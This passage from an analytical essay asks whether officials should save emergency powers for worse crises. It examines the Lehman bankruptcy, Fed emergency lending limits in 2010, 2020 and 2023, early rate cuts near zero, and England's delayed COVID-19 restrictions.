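If the law did not decide the matter, politics probably played a part. The Commission concluded that officials decided not to rescue Lehman for several reasons, including the lack of a buyer, fear of the political reaction, a mistaken belief that the damage would be manageable, and concern about moral hazard (the tendency of firms to take more risks if they expect a rescue). Paulson says that "no public money" was a bargaining tactic to make the private firms pay. A Fed planning document supports him, because it advised officials to settle in advance how much they would finance and to hide this from the bankers. But the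 tactic explains officials' conduct on Thursday and Friday better than on Sunday afternoon, when there was no buyer left to bargain with and the Fed still restricted Lehman's borrowing.

None of this amounts to saving a power for a worse crisis. Patricia Mosser, a senior vice president at the New York Fed, came closest to that argument when she wrote in a September 10 email that another rescue like Bear's would be a "horrible precedent" and that its "reputation cost" was too high. Paulson seems to have worried more about blame. Only the Fed could legally approve a loan, but Ball thinks its officials deferred to Paulson partly because they wanted the Treasury's political support. Lehman is therefore better evidence of what happens after officials withhold a power than of how they reason when they try to preserve one.

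### What the bankruptcy cost

Bernanke has said that he never doubted the bankruptcy would be a catastrophe, but officials' statements at the time suggest that they were less sure. On September 12, according to Paulson's memoir, Bernanke told him they could "only hope" that markets had had enough time to prepare. When the Fed's interest-rate committee met on September 16, three regional Fed presidents praised the decision to let Lehman fail, and the committee left rates unchanged. Alvarez said in 2010 that he thought the bankruptcy's effects had been greater than officials expected. In terms of the earlier calculation, officials underestimated *a*, the harm that acting would avert, although they had been studying Lehman for six months.

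Some of the damage is easy to trace to Lehman. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund, lost money on Lehman's short-term debt, and investors then pulled out of other money market funds. Those funds were big buyers of commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies sell to finance their daily business, so the run made it hard for companies like General Motors to borrow. In London, the administrator of Lehman's bankrupt brokerage seized customers' assets, and hedge funds concluded that their money might not be safe at any investment bank.

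Credit spreads jumped too. LIBOR, the rate at which banks lend to one another for weeks or months, moved much further above the expected overnight rate, a sign that banks doubted each other's survival. The price of insuring the remaining investment banks' debt also rose.

The rescues that followed were much larger than the $88 billion Ball thinks Lehman needed. Besides the AIG loan, the Fed set up a program that held $335 billion of commercial paper by the end of 2008, about a fifth of what US corporations had issued. Congress authorized another $700 billion. These figures are higher than the final cost because they measure loans and spending limits, and the Fed eventually got back everything it lent to buy AIG's troubled mortgage investments.

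They also include problems that Lehman did not cause. AIG had asked for help six days before the bankruptcy. Merrill Lynch, another big investment bank, agreed that same weekend to sell itself to Bank of America, and the large lenders Washington Mutual and Wachovia were already in trouble. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, told the Commission that the crisis would probably have happened anyway, along a different path. Edward Lazear, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, compared the crisis to popcorn in a hot oven, where if one kernel had not popped, another soon would have. Paulson told PBS that Lehman was a symptom of the crisis, in *Henry Paulson wishes he had today's regulatory tools*. John Thain, Merrill's chief executive, however, called letting Lehman fail the biggest mistake of the crisis.

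It seems reasonable to conclude that Lehman's failure caused the losses at the Reserve Primary Fund and the seizure in London, and made the panic spread faster and more widely. It did not create the bad mortgages at other firms or AIG's shortage of cash. A rescue might have prevented much of the panic, but the government would still have needed to put capital into the banks.

The earlier rescue of Bear Stearns may have made Lehman's failure more harmful. A member of the Commission, writing in Fortune (2015), argues that saving the smallest of the investment banks led investors to expect that the government would save any larger one, and that they panicked when it did not. The Commission as a whole agreed that the inconsistency added to the panic. Using a power once can therefore make withholding it later more harmful, even if nobody tries to take the power away. The comparison of *a* with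 *p* × *D* × *A* leaves out this effect, which is a reason to refuse the first rescue but gives little support to refusing the second.

### Did holding back win the bank rescue law?

In October 2008 Congress created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), a $700 billion fund that let the Treasury put capital into banks. Bernanke wrote in his memoir that Congress would never have acted without "the failure of some large firm" and the damage that came with it. Paulson says Lehman's failure "catalyzed the political system", and the Associated Press (2010) described the link in similar terms. They are probably right that something dreadful had to happen first, since the House voted down the first version of the bill even after Lehman's collapse and the AIG loan.

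But lawmakers acted because the damage frightened them, not to reward Paulson for his restraint. The argument for holding back depends on an official being able to accept a small harm now and keep lawmakers' goodwill for later, but Congress passed TARP only after a very large harm. An official who followed this example would be allowing a disaster in order to get a better law.

Repeated use of the emergency power, including for the AIG loan, may have pushed Congress to write a better law, just as letting Lehman fail may have. CU Times' *The Paulson Bernanke 700 Billion Bailout Plea Lays an Egg in Congress* (2008) reports that on September 19 Frank complained that it was odd for an "unelected official" to go around deciding who got a loan. It also describes growing calls for a comprehensive plan to replace one-off rescues.

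It is also unclear whether a large firm had to collapse before Congress would act. In July, Congress had given Paulson his power over Fannie and Freddie while both were still operating, although he says they had to be close to implosion before it would do so. And if Lehman had survived, another large firm's failure a few weeks later might have had the same effect.

The October law that created TARP also slightly curtailed the Treasury's emergency powers. In September the Treasury had used its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which exists mainly for dealing in currencies, to guarantee money market funds, and the law barred it from doing so again.

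### The limits on Section 13(3)

Congress narrowed Section 13(3) considerably in the Dodd-Frank Act, which took effect in July 2010, even though officials had let Lehman fail. The Federal Reserve added details in a rule it adopted in 2015.

| | Before Dodd-Frank | Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Fed rule (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may borrow | Any individual, partnership or corporation | Only participants in a program with "broad-based eligibility" | At least five borrowers must be eligible |
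| Rescuing particular companies | Allowed | No program may exist to help a single company avoid bankruptcy or to take assets off its balance sheet | The ban covers any number of specific companies |
| Insolvent borrowers | Allowed | Barred | The ban covers firms that have generally failed to pay undisputed debts in the past 90 days |
| Security | Enough to satisfy the Reserve Bank | The Fed must value all collateral, under procedures designed to protect taxpayers from losses | Loans must also carry a penalty interest rate |
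| Treasury's role | None | The secretary must approve each program in advance | The secretary must also approve any extension beyond a year |
| Disclosure | No specific duty in the four conditions | The Fed must publish information and report to Congress | The Fed must explain a program within seven days |

Congress kept the requirements for unusual and exigent circumstances and for five votes before emergency lending, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Issues Final Rule on Emergency Lending* notes.

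The 2015 rule gives the Bear Stearns and AIG loans as examples of what the Fed may no longer do. It also lists programs from 2008 that would still be lawful, including the PDCF and the commercial paper program. Congress therefore took away the Fed's power to rescue a single company but let it keep the power to support a whole market. The commercial paper program alone was far larger than the AIG loan, so who received the money seems to have mattered more than the amount.

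This is good evidence that using a power on an early incident makes it more likely to be curtailed, which is one premise of the case for restraint, but poor evidence for the premise that holding back makes curtailment less likely. Officials refused to rescue Lehman after rescuing Bear Stearns and before rescuing AIG, and they still lost the power to rescue individual companies. To keep it, they would probably have had to refuse Bear Stearns and AIG as well, and Geithner thought letting AIG fail looked like "a formula for a second Great Depression".

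*D*, the added risk of losing the power, may therefore have been close to zero for Lehman. The Fed had already angered Congress over Bear and was about to do so again over AIG, so one more rescue might have changed little. *D* could even have been negative if a loan to Lehman had calmed the panic and made some of the later rescues unnecessary. But it could also have been positive, because a large loss on Lehman might well have led Congress to write a harsher law. Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, told the Commission that if the Fed had lent without adequate collateral, the hearings would have been about how it wasted taxpayers' money.

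Timing further weakens the case for restraint. Dodd-Frank took effect 22 months after Lehman's bankruptcy, while AIG needed its loan within two days. Congress could not have repealed Section 13(3) between Sunday and Tuesday, so lending to Lehman would not have removed the Fed's legal power to lend to AIG. At most, a Lehman loan might have made officials less willing to face more criticism. Ball thinks Lehman's failure made the AIG rescue somewhat easier to justify to politicians, although Fed officials have not discussed the politics of that decision.

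People still disagree about how much power the Fed lost. The Equitable Growth piece expresses doubt that Dodd-Frank reduced the Fed's discretion much. The approval requirement gave future Treasury secretaries a legal right to the veto that Paulson had exercised by force of personality. Dodd-Frank also created a new procedure for closing failing financial firms, and Paulson told PBS in 2013 that he would have loved to have the tools regulators had by then. Some lawmakers wanted to go further. Patrikis notes in *Federal Reserve Board Limits Emergency Lending* that several bills before Congress in 2015 would have required restrictions on the Fed's emergency lending. The Fed kept the power to run broad programs and used it on a large scale in 2020.

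## The Federal Reserve in 2020: wide use with a promise to put the tools away

In March 2020, as COVID-19 closed businesses and companies struggled to borrow, the Fed did the opposite of what it had done with Lehman. Over the next few weeks it announced nine emergency programs under Section 13(3), the first before anyone knew how much economic damage the pandemic would do. According to Labonte (2021), in *The Federal Reserve's Response to COVID-19*, four of the nine were revivals of programs from 2008. The other five went further by supporting corporate bonds, business loans and the debts of states and cities.

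In an April 9 speech, *Covid-19 and the economy*, Fed chair Jerome Powell (2020) promised to use the emergency powers "forcefully, proactively, and aggressively", but within two limits. First, he said they were "lending powers, not spending powers". The Fed could make only secured loans to solvent borrowers who were expected to repay in full, and anyone who would struggle to repay needed help from Congress instead. Second, he said that once the recovery was well under way, "we will put these emergency tools away."

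Powell repeated the promise in May, in *Current economic issues*. When asked that day about Congress's spending plans, he declined to take a position. "It's not our role to supervise Congress; it's actually the other way around," he said, according to Arizent's *Fed can do only so much to limit pandemic's economic hit*.

Powell's way of protecting a power differed from the restraint discussed so far. He used the power as much as he thought the crisis required, and tried to reassure lawmakers about its purpose and duration. He could do so partly because March 2020 looked much more like a worse crisis than an early incident. The case is therefore a good test of whether a power can survive heavy use, but it is less useful for deciding whether to use one on something small.

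### How the Fed tried to protect its authority

Since Dodd-Frank, the Fed has needed the Treasury's approval for any emergency program, and in 2020 the Treasury also provided money. The CARES Act, the relief law of March 27, provided up to $500 billion, most of it to cover losses on Fed programs. The Treasury invested some of this in companies that the Fed had set up to buy bonds or loans, and the Fed lent those companies the rest of the money they needed. Any losses came out of the Treasury's share first. For corporate bonds, the Treasury pledged $75 billion to support as much as $750 billion of purchases, so at full size the program could lose a tenth of its money before the Fed lost anything.

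Taxpayers bore the risk either way, but Congress had now voted to take it. That made the Fed's political position much safer than in September 2008, when it lent to AIG without such a vote.

The arrangement also stretched the law. The Fed cannot normally buy corporate bonds, so it lent to a company it controlled, which bought them. Labonte points out that this was legally a secured loan, although in economic terms the Fed had bought the bonds. Dodd-Frank neither authorized nor prohibited the practice.

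The interest rate on the loans was meant to limit their use. The Fed's 2015 rule requires a penalty rate, set above the market rate in normal times, so that borrowers return to private lenders when they can. The markup was small in some programs, though.

The Fed also had to tell congressional committees who was borrowing and how much, within seven days of any assistance and every 30 days after that. It published details of individual transactions for the programs with CARES Act money. The Fed was still reporting to Congress in May 2026, six years after the programs began, as its *2026 Reports to Congress Pursuant to Section 13(3)* (2026) show.

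Every program also had an end date. Extending one required the votes of five Fed governors and the Treasury secretary's approval. The CARES Act separately barred the Treasury from making new investments in the programs after December 31, 2020.

The Fed was most cautious about cities and companies. Its municipal program was open to states, to counties with at least 500,000 residents and to cities with at least 250,000, with some exceptions for less populous states. It bought only debt that matured within three years and would be repaid from taxes or other revenues. Its only two borrowers were the State of Illinois and New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority. Powell told Congress that the Fed did not design programs for individual industries, because the law required broad eligibility.

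The Fed was still drawn into politics because officials had to decide which cities were large enough and which companies were creditworthy enough to qualify. Easier terms would have meant more losses and more accusations of bailouts, but stricter terms would have left more borrowers without help.

### Announced capacity and actual lending

The programs with CARES Act money could have supported $1.95 trillion of lending and purchases. Their actual lending and purchases totaled about $41 billion, according to *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The table uses Labonte's figures for the end of 2020.

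| Program | Announced limit | Outstanding at end of 2020 | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | $750 billion | $14.1 billion | 1.9% |
| Main Street (loans to mid-sized businesses and nonprofits) | $600 billion | $16.5 billion | 2.8% |
| States and cities | $500 billion | $6.4 billion | 1.3% |
| Securities backed by consumer and business loans | $100 billion | $3.7 billion | 3.7% |
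| Total | $1,950 billion | $40.7 billion | 2.1% |

The corporate bond program is the best evidence that an announcement can achieve most of a program's effect. One of its two facilities, set up to buy new bonds directly from companies, never bought any, yet companies issued a record amount of bonds in 2020. Pat Toomey, a Republican senator who had helped negotiate this part of the CARES Act, said in a December speech that credit was flowing again "within days", which he gave as proof that the programs had done their job (Toomey 2020, in *Coronavirus*).

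A backstop works like Paulson's "bazooka", but it can encourage new loans as well as prevent runs. Powell (2020) said on April 29, in *Chair Powell’s Press Conference*, that a backstop can increase "the willingness of private lenders to extend credit".

But we can't assume the announcements were the only reason the programs did not have to lend more. The Fed had also cut interest rates almost to zero, and it added about $1.2 trillion to its securities holdings in April alone. The CARES Act provided $2.2 trillion in relief. Any of these could have calmed the bond market.

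Some programs also went unused because borrowers found the terms unattractive. Labonte notes that private credit was often available on better terms, even after the Fed repeatedly improved its own. Reg Report's *Report finds use of Fed lending facilities relatively limited* (2020) describes an earlier GAO finding that the terms deterred some borrowers. This seems especially relevant to Main Street. Mid-sized businesses mostly borrow from banks, and banks tightened their lending standards in 2020 while the bond market boomed. An announcement that reassured bond investors may have done little for these businesses.

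The Fed did have to lend in other markets. Its program for money market funds made 568 loans in its first week, to help 102 funds pay investors who wanted their money back. The program's lending peaked at $53 billion in April, and it made no new loans after April 23. Even so, the Fed's emergency lending of all kinds peaked below $200 billion, compared with $710 billion in the 2008 crisis.

Powell's distinction between lending and spending proved fairly accurate. By September 2025 the Fed had returned about $100.5 billion of the $102.5 billion that the Treasury had paid into the CARES Act programs. The Main Street program did less well. By January 2026 borrowers had fully repaid 70 percent of its 1,830 loans, and GAO classed the other 30 percent as loss-making or at risk of loss.

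### What central bankers say about saving tools

In 2018, ten years after Lehman Brothers collapsed, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson, who had managed that crisis, warned that the government was less prepared to fight the next one. Bernanke told Marketplace (2018) that the tools were "mostly better", although Congress had taken some away. Bloomberg's *Bernanke, Geithner, Paulson Voice Some Concern About Next Crisis* (2018) reported that officials then at the Fed appeared more confident. In September the three asked Congress, in a New York Times opinion article titled *What We Need to Fight the Next Financial Crisis*, to restore the tools it had removed, including the power of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) to guarantee bank debt on a large scale and the Treasury's power to guarantee money market funds.

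In *Firefighting*, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019) write that public anger at the rescues led politicians to weaken the government's powers, and that this will probably make the next crisis worse. That fear is behind the argument for restraint, but they don't conclude that they should have used the powers less. Once a crisis threatens the whole system, they say, "underreacting is much more dangerous than overreacting", whatever the political consequences.

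They do favor holding back early on, when officials can't yet tell a small crisis from a large one, because of moral hazard. They do not say that officials should let a firm fail to stay on good terms with Congress. Geithner came close to acknowledging the political problem at a 2018 event, where he said that helping big banks before they had to be nationalized was economically sound but politically treacherous, according to Brookings' *Ten years after the financial crisis*.

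The American Prospect disputes that Congress took away routine crisis tools, arguing that the government had never used large-scale guarantees of bank debt or investment funds before 2008. Paulson was less gloomy in person. When asked whether regulators could handle a crisis like 2008 today, he replied that "you're not going to get me to say that we couldn't" (Reg Report, *Former Fed, Treasury leaders voice confidence in regulators*, 2018).

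The pandemic soon partly tested the warning, and Congress did better than the three had feared. The CARES Act restored both guarantee powers until the end of 2020. If lawmakers will return a power when a crisis comes, losing it beforehand matters less than the argument for restraint assumes. But restoring these powers took a visible emergency for which nobody blamed the banks, and a Congress able to pass a huge law within weeks. An official could not count on either in an emergency that unfolds over two days.

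In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that central bankers have great power without having to face voters, so legislators should set their purposes and limits in advance, including what they may do in an emergency. He thinks elected politicians should make the choices that create large winners and losers, and that central bankers who reach the limits of their mandate should go back to the legislature rather than improvise.

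This demand would limit a power's scope but still let officials use it quickly. Labonte quotes Tucker's version of the classic rule for central banks in a panic, which is to "lend early and freely" to solvent firms, against good collateral and at high rates. Tucker's position would support much of what the Fed did in 2020, since Congress had voted money for the programs and the Treasury had approved them. It fits less well with the Fed's purchases of corporate bonds through a specially created company, because Congress had never clearly said whether the Fed could do that.

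The weakness of fixing limits in advance is that legislators usually have the last crisis in mind. When Congress passed Dodd-Frank, it was thinking about AIG and had no reason to ask whether the Fed should lend to a transit authority that had lost its passengers.

### Why a central bank with little room should cut sooner

Interest rate cuts are the one tool central bankers clearly can run out of. A central bank lowers its short-term rate to encourage borrowing and spending, but it can't go much below zero, because people would rather hold cash than pay to lend. Economists call this limit the zero lower bound. If the rate is already low, it may seem sensible to save the remaining cuts for a serious recession.

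In *Living life near the ZLB* (Williams, 2019), John Williams, president of the New York Fed, argued the opposite in July 2019, advising, "Don't keep your powder dry." He reasoned that a central bank with plenty of room to cut interest rates can wait to see whether bad news turns into a recession, but one with little room should cut at the first sign of trouble.

He was drawing on research he had done with David Reifschneider two decades before. Reifschneider and Williams (1999), in *Three Lessons for Monetary Policy in a Low Inflation Era*, published in a journal in 2000, used the Fed's model of the US economy to compare ways of setting rates near zero. Their starting point was the Taylor rule, a standard formula for the interest rate. In its usual form, with a 2 percent inflation target, it is

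*i* = *r*\* + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5*y*.

Here *i* is the central bank's rate, π is inflation, and *y* is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its normal capacity. *r*\* is the inflation-adjusted rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy, which Williams put at about 0.5 percent in 2019. With inflation at 2 percent and output at capacity, the rule gives 2.5 percent. If inflation falls to 1 percent and output to 6 percent below capacity, it gives −2 percent. The central bank can only cut to about zero, which leaves its rate about two percentage points too high.

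Reifschneider and Williams changed the rule in two ways. Under the first change, the central bank cuts rates before the downturn, to make up in advance for the stimulus it won't be able to provide later. Under the second, it keeps rates low for longer afterward. People who expect low rates to last will accept lower rates on long-term bonds today, so a promise to keep rates low helps even while the short-term rate is stuck at zero.

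Saving a rate cut for later achieves little. Suppose the rate is 2 percent when trouble appears, and a severe recession follows six months later. One central bank waits for the recession, then cuts to zero. Another cuts to 1 percent straight away, then to zero when the recession comes. Both end up at zero, but the second economy has had six extra months of cheaper borrowing. The stimulus comes mainly from the level of the rate, so a bigger final cut doesn't make up for the delay. The earlier cut may also make the recession milder.

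Waiting to cut interest rates can even reduce the room for later cuts that a central bank is trying to preserve. If inflation stays too low, people start to expect low inflation and lenders accept lower rates, so the central bank enters the next downturn with a lower rate.

Early cuts are risky too, because if the trouble passes, the central bank may have encouraged inflation or risky borrowing for nothing. The case for cutting early also comes largely from model simulations. When investors took Williams's speech as a sign of a large cut that month, a New York Fed spokesman said the speech was theoretical, according to Robb (2019), in *Fed’s wisest strategy is to cut interest rates at first sign*. But Richard Clarida, the Fed's vice chair, also said that week that policymakers didn't need to wait until things got bad, as Axios' *Fed wants to "vaccinate the economy" with rate cuts* (2019)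 reported.

The Fed cut rates by three-quarters of a point in the second half of 2019. When the pandemic came, it could cut by only another point and a half before reaching zero. By comparison, it had cut by 2.8 to 10.4 points after the interest-rate peaks between 1957 and 1989. If the Fed had saved the 2019 cuts for a worse crisis, it would still have stopped at zero in March 2020, and borrowers would have paid more in the meantime.

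Legal authority is not used up in this way, because an order reduces it only if a legislature or court reacts. The interest-rate argument therefore doesn't address the main worry about emergency powers, which is that using one may provoke its removal. In the threshold formula, the argument bears on *b*, the later harm that early action prevents, but not on *D*.

Williams's reasoning also applies to a power that is about to expire for unrelated reasons. An official who saves such a power may gain nothing from it, as with an unused rate cut.

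### The dispute over closing the programs

The Treasury, not the Fed, decided when to end the emergency programs that had CARES Act money. On November 19, 2020, two weeks after President Trump lost the election, Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told Powell that those programs would end on December 31. In *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities*, Mnuchin (2020) asked for a 90-day extension of the other four. He said that the programs he was closing had "clearly achieved their objective", according to Good Morning America, and that Congress could spend the remaining $455 billion on something else.

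As COVID-19 cases surged, the Fed objected publicly, saying it would prefer to keep the "full suite" of programs as a backstop for a "still-strained and vulnerable economy", The Independent reported. Mnuchin was unmoved. "They always like to keep things open," he told BNN Bloomberg (2020). The next day Powell (2020), in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, agreed to return the unused money but noted that the Treasury had other funds that could support new programs.

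Mnuchin said he was following Congress's intent, but the CARES Act only stopped the Treasury from putting in new money. As Labonte explains, the programs could have continued with the money they had, because they had lent so little of it. They still needed the Treasury secretary's approval. That requirement had helped to make the Fed's lending politically acceptable in March, but it also allowed one official to end it in November. Mnuchin closed the programs that were still growing and extended ones whose use was falling.

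Toomey wanted to stop the next administration from reopening the Fed facilities. He called this "the most important thing to me" in a $900 billion relief bill, though he conceded that some might see it as redundant, according to Roll Call's *Toomey digs in on ‘redundant’ Fed facilities provision* (2020). Bernanke publicly urged Congress to leave the Fed's emergency powers "fully intact", according to BloombergQuint's *Republicans will keep trying to limit Fed’s emergency loan power*.

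The final law took back $429 billion and barred the Fed from reopening the corporate bond, municipal and Main Street programs. Toomey's original wording would also have blocked "similar" programs. The compromise covered only a program "that is the same", according to the Structured Finance Association, and Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how much that ruled out.

This was curtailment after wide use, but Toomey objected to what Democrats might do with the programs next, which doesn't fit the usual story of a backlash. He thought the programs had worked better than he had hoped. A bill the House had passed would have required the Fed to offer states and cities ten-year loans at 0.25 percent interest, and he feared that a Democratic Treasury would use loans to companies to promote unions or change the makeup of corporate boards. Lending less in April would not have removed that fear.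 Refusing to create the municipal and corporate programs might have, but it would have left the bond market without a backstop when it most needed one.

The Fed lost much less than it had in 2010. It kept Section 13(3), and Toomey insisted that he had not touched the Fed's ability to act in emergencies. Powell's limits may have helped, since he could point to small losses, published transactions and a promise to stop. But the Fed also faced a crisis that nobody blamed on its borrowers, and Democrats fought to narrow the ban.

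### Section 13(3) in March 2023

The Fed used the power again a little over two years later. Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed Signature Bank two days later. The same day, the Fed announced the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year. The Treasury approved the program and provided $25 billion to cover losses, and Congress did not have to pass a law.

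The new program followed the pattern of 2020, with broad eligibility, Treasury backing and an end date, but it was more generous in one respect. Rising interest rates had reduced the market value of banks' government bonds, but the Fed lent against them at face value, so a bank could borrow more than its collateral would sell for. The law requires enough security to protect taxpayers, but evidently still leaves the Fed considerable discretion.

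Pricing turned out to be a weak safeguard. The rate on the loans followed market expectations, and by late 2023 it had fallen below the rate the Fed paid banks on their deposits. Banks could borrow from the Fed, deposit the money there and keep the difference. The Fed raised the loan rate in January 2024, when the loans had reached almost $170 billion, and stopped making new loans on March 11, as planned.

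So three years after its widest use of Section 13(3), the Fed could still set up a large program over a weekend. But the 2023 program lent only to banks, and the December 2020 ban concerned lending to companies, states and cities, so the program does not show that the ban was harmless. The next serious freeze in the bond market will be a harder test, because the Fed would have to design a corporate program different enough from the 2020 one to be lawful and persuade the Treasury secretary to approve it.

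## England in March 2020: restrictions delayed for fear that people would tire of them

While the Fed was announcing its lending programs, health officials in London were trying to save the public's patience for the peak of the epidemic. They thought people would put up with severe restrictions for only so long. At a press conference on March 9, 2020, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that if the government acted too early, people would become fatigued and the measures would be hard to sustain. Two days later, he wrote in an email to the epidemiologist David Hunter, "My main concern at the moment is sustainability if we go too early" (Whitty 2023).

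From March 13 the government asked people with symptoms to stay at home for seven days. On March 16 it advised households to quarantine if anyone in them fell ill, and advised everyone to keep their distance from others. Schools, pubs and restaurants closed from March 20, and on March 23 Prime Minister Boris Johnson ordered people to stay at home.

The argument for waiting was that people can keep up restrictions for only a limited number of weeks, and restrictions prevent the most harm when infections are highest, so officials should wait until the peak is near. The argument holds only if the peak will come at about the same time whatever officials do. If early restrictions can stop infections from growing, officials have no fixed peak to save people's patience for.

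Officials expected a peak because they were working from a plan for influenza. In its action plan of March 3, the government assumed that the country could slow the virus but not stop it, according to the executive summary of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's report, reproduced in full in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel of experts that advises ministers in a crisis, therefore recommended delaying restrictions until nearer the peak.

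### Where "behavioural fatigue" came from

The origin of the idea is unclear. Critics often linked it to David Halpern, who ran the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that had started as the government's "nudge unit". RealKM's *Nudge theory is a poor substitute for hard science* found little evidence for the idea. On March 4, SAGE's behavioral science subgroup, SPI-B, was noncommittal about how people would respond to a lockdown and noted that there was little evidence on behavioral measures in a pandemic. After Halpern discussed the government's approach in interviews, more than 600 researchers signed a letter questioning the evidence that people would tire of restrictions.

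SAGE itself soon rejected this reasoning. According to the minutes of its March 13 meeting, the difficulty of keeping up a behavior was no reason to delay a measure that was justified on epidemiological grounds.

By then the claim had spread beyond the government. When the first restriction was announced, an outside expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that "evidence indicates" people become fatigued if measures start too early. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one witness blames the influence of nudge theory, which the witness believes treats the public as too biased to reason with. That influence may explain why the idea appealed to some people in government, but it is a less convincing explanation of Whitty's view, since a doctor who has seen patients give up on a treatment would have reason to worry about compliance anyway.

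The Inquiry's report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), found that having behavioral scientists in SPI-B, the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street sometimes left nobody accountable for advice, including the advice on fatigue. Graham Medley, who co-chaired SAGE's modeling subgroup, told the Inquiry that the subgroup's links with SPI-B were "non-existent initially". So at first, the people modeling when restrictions should start had no regular contact with the people who studied how long the public might follow them.

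### The other reasons for waiting

Officials also feared a second peak. At the March 13 meeting, SAGE's members agreed unanimously that completely suppressing the virus would lead to one once the government lifted the measures. Most of the population would still have no immunity, so this would happen even if people never tired of restrictions. A second peak in winter would also hit hospitals at their busiest. The fear of fatigue made a second peak look worse, since people who had tired of restrictions in spring might refuse to stay at home again.

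The third reason was that officials did not know how far the virus had spread. They had counted only 39 cases by March 3, and then stopped testing in the community because they were short of tests. On March 12, Johnson acknowledged that the true number of cases was "perhaps much higher" than the number confirmed (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson holds a press conference on coronavirus*, 2025). The Inquiry found that experts had not advised a change of policy by then because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading (Pym, *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*). Whitty also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containing it.

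SAGE also worried about the social and economic harm of long restrictions, so it is hard to say how much the fear of fatigue alone delayed them. On March 13 SAGE concluded that there were several times more cases than it had thought, and that the epidemic would overwhelm hospitals even if people isolated and kept their distance. Within three days officials had abandoned the plan to wait, although nobody had learned anything new about how long people would comply. The mistaken picture of the epidemic therefore probably delayed restrictions more than the fear of fatigue did, though that fear gave officials a reason to be comfortable with waiting.

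### What the Inquiry found

Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its report on the government's main decisions on November 20, 2025. The report, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, summed up the response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". Its executive summary says that the idea of behavioral fatigue "had no grounding in behavioural science and proved damaging".

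Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that it might have been shorter, or conceivably unnecessary, if the government had introduced the measures of March 16 sooner. She rejected the view that it was wrong to impose a lockdown at all, since by March 23 ministers had clear advice that far more people would die without one. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* blames the earlier failure to act for leaving ministers in that position.

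Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the inquiry's report doesn't explore why scientific advisers accepted the fatigue assumption uncritically. The finding about fragmented advice partly explains this, but not why senior advisers presented a guess about public behavior with so much confidence.

### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The report's best-known figure is that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave, up to July 1, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. It comes from Knock and colleagues (2021), who modeled how the virus spread in care homes and the wider community and fitted the model to data from each English region. They estimated that the earlier lockdown could have cut deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 (95 percent credible interval 15,900 to 38,400), which would mean between about 10,000 and 33,000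 fewer deaths.

The Inquiry's summary left out the range and said that modeling had "established" the figure. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that this wording overstated the certainty and that the summary misdescribed the scenario. Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the figure to the Inquiry, had confirmed to the regulator that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of March 16 a week earlier. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive, but replied that the modeling paper had not made the scenario clear and that the Inquiry's conclusion rested on all its evidence.

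The correction matters a good deal for judging whether the legal order of March 23 came too late, but less for judging the decision to wait, because officials delayed the voluntary measures too. The model in effect compares the real sequence with one in which the voluntary advice came on March 9, the day Whitty warned against going too early, and the lockdown came on March 16.

The estimate also depends on whether people would have responded to earlier measures as strongly as they did to the real ones. By March 23 almost 300 people had died, more than 100 of them in the previous two days. A week earlier the danger was less visible, and some people might have ignored the same instructions. If so, the model overstates the number of lives that earlier measures would have saved.

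Other critics doubt that the lockdown did much. UnHerd (2025) accused the Inquiry of refusing to consider peer-reviewed research on lockdowns and mortality. Wood, Wit and colleagues (2024), in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, argue that official presentations tended to overstate the risk from the virus and understate the risks of the response. In an earlier paper, the statistician Simon Wood had used the dates of deaths to estimate the dates of infections, and concluded that infections were probably falling before the lockdown began.

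If Wood is right, infections started to fall because of the advice of March 16 and the closures that followed. That weakens the case for a compulsory lockdown, but it also weakens the case for having waited, because the government could have introduced those measures earlier. There is some evidence against him. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* quotes a letter, written the day before the lockdown, complaining that Londoners were crowding shopping streets and public transport despite the advice. But crowding in one city is weak evidence of whether people across the country had cut their contacts enough.

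A harder problem is that the count stops on July 1. Officials who feared a second peak could object that an earlier lockdown would have postponed some deaths until winter. Vaccination began in December 2020, so some people who avoided infection in spring would have been vaccinated before they were exposed to the virus, although nobody could have promised that in March.

### Did people tire of restrictions?

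The broadest study of the question is *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick and colleagues, 2021), which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry lists among its evidence. The study uses surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020, and data on movement and government policy in 124 countries.

People wore masks more and more as the year went on, but they kept their distance from others less. The decline in distancing slowed over time and partly reversed in the later months, and it was smaller in countries where people trusted one another more. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes a habit, while staying away from friends and family gets harder the longer it lasts.

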